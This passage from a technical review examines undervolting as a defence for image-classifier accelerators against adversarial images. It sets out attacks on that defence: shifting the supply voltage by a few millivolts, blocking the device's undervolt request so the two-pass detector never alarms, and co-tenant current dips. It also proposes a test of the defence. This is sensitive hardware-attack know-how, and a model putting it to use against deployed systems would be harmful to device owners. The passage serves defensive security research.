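An attacker who lowers the voltage doesn't need an adversarial image. At one fault in 1,000, AlexNet gets only 19% of ordinary images right, and the other four networks get between 17% and 30%. Every user would notice this. By contrast, raising the voltage improves accuracy on ordinary images by less than 3 percentage points. An owner checking the device with labelled images would need about 1,000 for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Running one image several times would be quicker, because the scores stop varying once the faults have gone.

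Islam and colleagues also tried other attacks built on error-free copies, using AlexNet for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100.

| Attack and images | No faults | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 16.80% | 36.92% | 70.42% | 60.22% | 32.10% |
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 5.49% | 25.63% | 69.13% | 48.93% | 20.81% |
| C&W, CIFAR-100 | 10.38% | 30.50% | 68.03% | 53.80% | 25.68% |
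| PGD, CIFAR-100 | 10.44% | 30.56% | 68.06% | 53.86% | 25.74% |
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-100 | 1.51% | 21.63% | 67.93% | 44.93% | 16.81% |

Accuracy again peaks at a fault rate of one in 100,000. But these five rows are more alike than independent measurements should be. In every row, accuracy at one in 10,000 is exactly 23.30 points higher than at one in a million and 28.12 points higher than at one in 1,000. The C&W results for AlexNet don't share this pattern. Islam and colleagues don't explain the pattern, so someone should repeat the transfer tests before anyone relies on the exact figures.

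### How far the voltage has to move

On the laptop processor that Islam and colleagues tested, a drop of 8 millivolts raised the fault rate from about one in a billion multiplications to one in 100,000. The last tenfold increase took 3 millivolts, about a third of one percent of the supply voltage. In another test, at a voltage 15 millivolts lower still, the bit that failed most often was wrong in about one product in 1,700, so the overall fault rate was at least that high.

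If AlexNet's errors followed the same curve, an attacker could undo most of the protection by raising the voltage 3 millivolts, or ruin accuracy on ordinary images by lowering it perhaps 15 to 20 millivolts.

The single multiply-and-add unit that Islam and colleagues simulated was much less sensitive to voltage. They plotted its fault rate over a range of 190 millivolts, on a scale from one in 10 million to one in 100. Even if the rate covered that whole scale, each tenfold change would take 38 millivolts on average, compared with 2 on the processor, so an attacker would need a much larger shift to change the fault rate by the same factor.

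The accuracy figures came from software, so neither curve corresponds to them. Islam and colleagues also leave unclear whether the fault rate in those figures counts wrong multiplications or wrong layer outputs. If it counts layer outputs, the best setting involves far fewer wrong multiplications. The defended chip would then operate near the top of its critical region, and an even smaller rise in voltage would eliminate the errors.

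On the FPGA board that Majumdar and colleagues tested, the critical region, where the board makes errors but doesn't crash, was about 12 millivolts wide. An attacker who could shift the voltage by that much could move the board from anywhere in the region to the upper edge, where errors stop, or the lower edge, where the board crashes. Dynamic power would change by less than 4% across the region, so a power meter would give little warning of a voltage rise. Majumdar and colleagues don't give the error rate at each voltage, so their results aren't enough to calculate how much protection each millivolt provides.

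These narrow ranges are also a problem for the defender. Omidi and colleagues could undervolt their GPU only in steps of 6 millivolts. On the laptop processor, a step of that size could change the fault rate a hundredfold. An attacker who only wants to move the voltage away from the best setting doesn't need the fine control that a defender needs to keep it there.

### The two-pass detector

The detection design of Majumdar and colleagues classifies each image once at nominal voltage and once undervolted, and raises an alarm if the labels differ. If an attacker keeps the chip at nominal voltage throughout and both passes use the same weights, the passes do the same calculation without errors and always agree, so the detector never raises an alarm. The attacker may not need to set a voltage, because the device has to lower its own voltage before each second pass, and blocking the request to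 lower it would be enough.

The full design uses fine-tuned weights w′ in the second pass, so at nominal voltage the detector still flags an image x when

F(x; w, h₀) ≠ F(x; w′, h₀)

where w is the original weights and h₀ the hardware at nominal voltage. Majumdar and colleagues never ran the tuned network without errors, so the number of remaining alarms is unknown. It may be substantial. At their lowest error rate, 0.02%, the network tuned on softened labels detected 81% of attacks on ImageNet, about twice as many as the network with ordinary tuning. Both made errors at the same rate, so much of that detection must have depended on the weights.

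Raising the voltage would leave this part of the protection in place but make it easier to attack. Without the errors, an attacker who knows both sets of weights could compute exact gradients for each network and use them to look for one image that fools both.

Lowering the voltage too far causes false alarms instead. At an error rate of 2%, even the tuned detector would flag about 20% of ordinary images. It would still flag almost every adversarial image, but the operator could no longer tell those from the false alarms and might switch the detector off.

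An attacker who lowers the voltage in both passes could again prevent detection. If the chip repeats its errors exactly and the weights are the same, both passes give the same label, though that label may be wrong.

### Precise control, brief dips and indirect influence

Raising the voltage takes little precision. On the FPGAs that Salami and colleagues tested, the error-free region covered a third of the nominal voltage, and an attacker could aim anywhere in it. Spoiling a network's answers without crashing the device takes more precision, because the attacker has to lower the voltage by the right few millivolts, which differ from chip to chip. An attacker with precise control could also raise the voltage for a single image and then restore it, so the defence would still work in later tests.

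A co-tenant who draws a sudden burst of current can lower the voltage but cannot raise it above the regulator's setting. On an accelerator with 256 multipliers running at 200 MHz, a dip of 100 nanoseconds lasts 20 clock cycles, long enough for 5,120 multiplications. Even if all of them went wrong, they would be only about one in 800,000 of the 4 billion multiplications in the earlier example inference. The defence itself, at one fault per 100,000 multiplications, causes about eight times as many errors. However, the dip's errors would fall close together, and *DeepStrike* found that strikes on one sensitive layer did much more harm than scattered ones. A dip could also crash a device already running close to its crash point.

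Some recovery systems might raise the voltage for such an attacker. *ReaLM* (2025) describes a system for running language models at low voltage that checks its calculations for errors. When it finds too many, it can repeat the calculation or raise the voltage. This system is not a defence against adversarial examples, but if an undervolted defence responded in the same way, a neighbour could cause a few voltage dips to trigger the response and remove the protective errors. Slowing the clock, which Boutros and colleagues suggest as a response to voltage attacks, would also remove these errors.

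An attacker who can heat a device also has some influence over its errors, but has to know whether heating makes faults more or less common on that type of chip.

The effect of a given voltage also depends on the workload. On the same GPU, Omidi and colleagues could train two of their networks at 0.806 volts, but VGG-6 needed 0.837. This 31-millivolt difference is larger than the critical region on Majumdar and colleagues' board, but it reflects whether training finished, so it doesn't show how the fault rate changed. *GAVINA* gives more direct evidence from circuit simulations, in which the chance of an error depended on the exact value the circuit was computing. Even an attacker who controls only the image may therefore be able to change the fault rate slightly.

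A neighbour could also raise the voltage by drawing less current. In the earlier example of a shared FPGA, a neighbour drawing 20 amperes lowered the supply by 10 millivolts through resistance alone. If the device calibrated its defence while that neighbour was busy, the supply would rise 10 millivolts above the calibrated level when the neighbour stopped. That rise is most of the width of the critical region on Majumdar and colleagues' board, and it could happen by accident. A regulator that measures the voltage at the chip would correct part of it. Nobody seems to have measured this effect on an undervolted defence.

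### The lost safety margin

A defence of this kind uses up the whole margin between the nominal voltage and the first faults. On the laptop processor that Islam and colleagues used, the first faults appeared about 100 millivolts below the starting voltage, and the last recorded ones about 145 millivolts below it. At a fault rate of one in 100,000, the voltage was only 30 millivolts above the bottom of that range. To freeze the machine from there, an attacker would need a voltage drop about a fifth as large as from the starting voltage.

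In an FPGA test by Boutros and colleagues, the strongest attack by a hostile neighbour on the same chip lowered the accelerator's highest usable clock speed by about 7% to 10%. At the safe clock speed, the timing margin absorbed this loss. The result suggests that the attack could matter more for an accelerator already running at its limit, which would have no margin. But Boutros and colleagues changed the accelerator's clock speed, not its supply voltage, and did not test an undervolted victim.

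The voltage margin matters most against weak attackers. An attacker who controls the regulator can cross it anyway, as the attacks on GPUs from a hostile hypervisor showed. A neighbour or a source of heat may shift the supply or the timing only slightly, which would usually not cause faults in a chip at nominal voltage. Defensive undervolting reduces this margin, so it exposes the device to attackers who could not have harmed it before.

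Undervolting could make one kind of attack harder. In *Lightning*, the attacker did the most damage by flipping a few sensitive bits at the right moment. If undervolting caused errors that varied from run to run, the effect of each flip would be less predictable. The benefit would be small if the chip repeated its errors, because the attacker could account for them when testing the attack beforehand.

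Software can also limit the damage by choosing which of several accelerators runs each layer of a network. *AFarePart* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, and its threat model includes deliberate voltage changes by insiders, dishonest vendors and people with physical access. In simulations where each of the four lowest bits of a 16-bit weight had a 20% chance of flipping, the method reduced the loss of accuracy by up to 9% compared with ignoring faults.

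Errors in the low bits are a poor model of undervolting, since the lowest bits never failed on Islam and colleagues' processor. Xie and colleagues simulated an array of multipliers and accumulators with 22-nanometre transistors and found frequent, large errors in the high bits. Debnath and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence of how well their method would limit the damage from a voltage attack.

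### Training networks to tolerate bit errors

A network can learn to tolerate the errors that a lower voltage causes. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to work with faulty memory, both to save energy and to protect them from attackers who lower the voltage. The networks store each weight as an integer, usually 8 bits long. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by one step, while flipping the highest changes it by half its range.

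The first change was to how the network converts its weights to whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest whole number and using only positive ones hardly affected accuracy without bit errors, but with 0.5% of the bits wrong, it cut the share of CIFAR-10 images misclassified from 24.8% to 11.3%.

Stutz and colleagues then clipped the weights during training, keeping each one within a narrow range. The network could no longer reach high confidence with a few large weights and had to rely on many, so a single wrong weight mattered less. To test this explanation, they trained another clipped network to be less confident in its answers. With 1% of the bits wrong, the error rate rose from 13.1% to 29.4%, as the explanation predicts.

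Finally, they flipped random bits during training. With w for the correct weights and w̃ for the same weights after the flips, the training minimises

E[ L(f(x; w̃), y) + L(f(x; w), y) ]

where f is the network, L the loss and y the correct label. The second term keeps the network accurate when its memory works properly. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images misclassified by 8-bit networks.

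| Training method | No bit errors | 0.5% of bits wrong | 1% of bits wrong | 1.5% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved conversion only | 4.3% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 68.7% |
| With clipping | 5.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| With clipping and random flips | 4.6% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 7.0% |

Clipping accounts for most of the improvement. *MCEL* (2026) also aims to avoid random flips, because they can reduce accuracy at high error rates and require a random decision for every bit. It changes the loss function instead. For models the owner cannot retrain, Sun and colleagues add a small network that alters the input so that the model performs better at low voltage.

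Stutz and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. Their network has 5.5 million weights, or 44 million bits. Flipping just 320 of them could make a network without clipping misclassify 91% of images, which is no better than guessing. Training on such attacks reduced the error rate to 26%, but 640 flips still raised it to 77%. An attacker who only lowers the voltage has much less control over which bits flip, so these tests are stricter than necessary for that case.

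The results apply less directly to errors in arithmetic, which the undervolting defences rely on. The nearest equivalent in Stutz and colleagues' tests is errors in the values that pass between layers. When 0.5% of the bits in those values were wrong, the network trained to tolerate faulty weights misclassified about 20% of images. Training to tolerate errors in those values alone reduced this to 10%. But a network trained to tolerate errors in its weights, inputs and intermediate values together misclassified 9.2% of images even without any errors, about twice as many as before.

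One of their experiments is directly relevant to fine-tuning for a single chip. They trained a network with one fixed pattern of memory errors, in which 2.5% of the bits were wrong, and it misclassified 7.9% of images. They then simulated a higher voltage, at which only 1% of the bits were wrong, all of them from the original pattern. The network now misclassified 14.1% of images, because it had learned to depend on the errors that had disappeared. With clipping, the misclassification rate rose only from 7.4% to 8.5%.

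The tuned network in Majumdar and colleagues' detector might react the same way when an attacker raises the voltage. It would then mislabel more ordinary images, and the extra alarms could warn the owner. Whether this happens depends on how closely the tuning fits the chip's errors, and the two experiments differ in where the errors occur.

Training a network to tolerate bit errors mainly protects it from an attacker who lowers the voltage. It gives no protection against adversarial images once an attacker has raised the voltage, and it may weaken an undervolting defence even when nobody changes the setting. The defence works because bit errors change the labels the network gives to adversarial images. If training makes all labels more stable, the network will also keep the attacker's label more often.

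The experiments of Majumdar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with softened labels can protect ordinary images without reducing detection. Stutz and colleagues measured bit errors on ordinary images, so their results don't show whether stronger tolerance of those errors would also preserve detection.

Undervolting hardly affected a trained network's accuracy on the GPU used by Omidi and colleagues. An attacker who lowered that GPU's voltage would probably have no visible effect until it crashed, but a defence that works during inference would probably gain little from undervolting it either.

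On hardware like the array that Xie and colleagues simulated, low voltage causes large errors, which could disrupt an adversarial image. An attacker who controls the voltage could do harm by raising it to remove those errors or lowering it to add more. Such an attacker therefore has the most to gain on the chips where undervolting is most likely to work as a defence.

### Testing the defence while the voltage moves

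None of the groups that proposed these defences tested them against an attacker who changes the voltage, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. The test would need an accelerator with its own supply. The defender would choose the weights and a voltage v₀ in advance, and the researchers would prepare 1,000 ordinary images, 1,000 adversarial images built on an error-free copy, and 1,000 built on the defended chip at v₀.

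Evaluators would run all 3,000 images at a series of voltages from the safe region down to the crash point, and record the labels, alarms and crashes. Ten runs at each of 50 voltages would take 1.5 million passes, or a little over four hours at 100 passes a second. At a few of the voltages, they should also build new adversarial images, since an attacker may be able to change the voltage before preparing the attack.

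The results could use a budget for voltage, similar to the limit on changes to an image. If A(v) is the accuracy under the strongest attack tried at voltage v, then the accuracy that the defender can count on when the attacker can move the voltage by up to δ is

min A(v), over all v with |v − v₀| ≤ δ.

If AlexNet's errors followed the laptop processor's curve, this would be at most 15% for a δ of 3 millivolts, compared with about 77% for a fixed voltage. Researchers should report voltage rises and drops separately, because another user of a shared chip may be able to cause only one of them.

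The researchers should also run the same weights on the same chip from nominal voltage, applying equal voltage drops, brief dips and temperature changes. The difference in accuracy and crashes would show the effect of the lost safety margin. They should then repeat the test with a network trained to tolerate bit errors. If that network withstood lower voltages but gave adversarial images the attacker's label more often at v₀, the owner would have to choose between protection against low voltage and protection against adversarial images.
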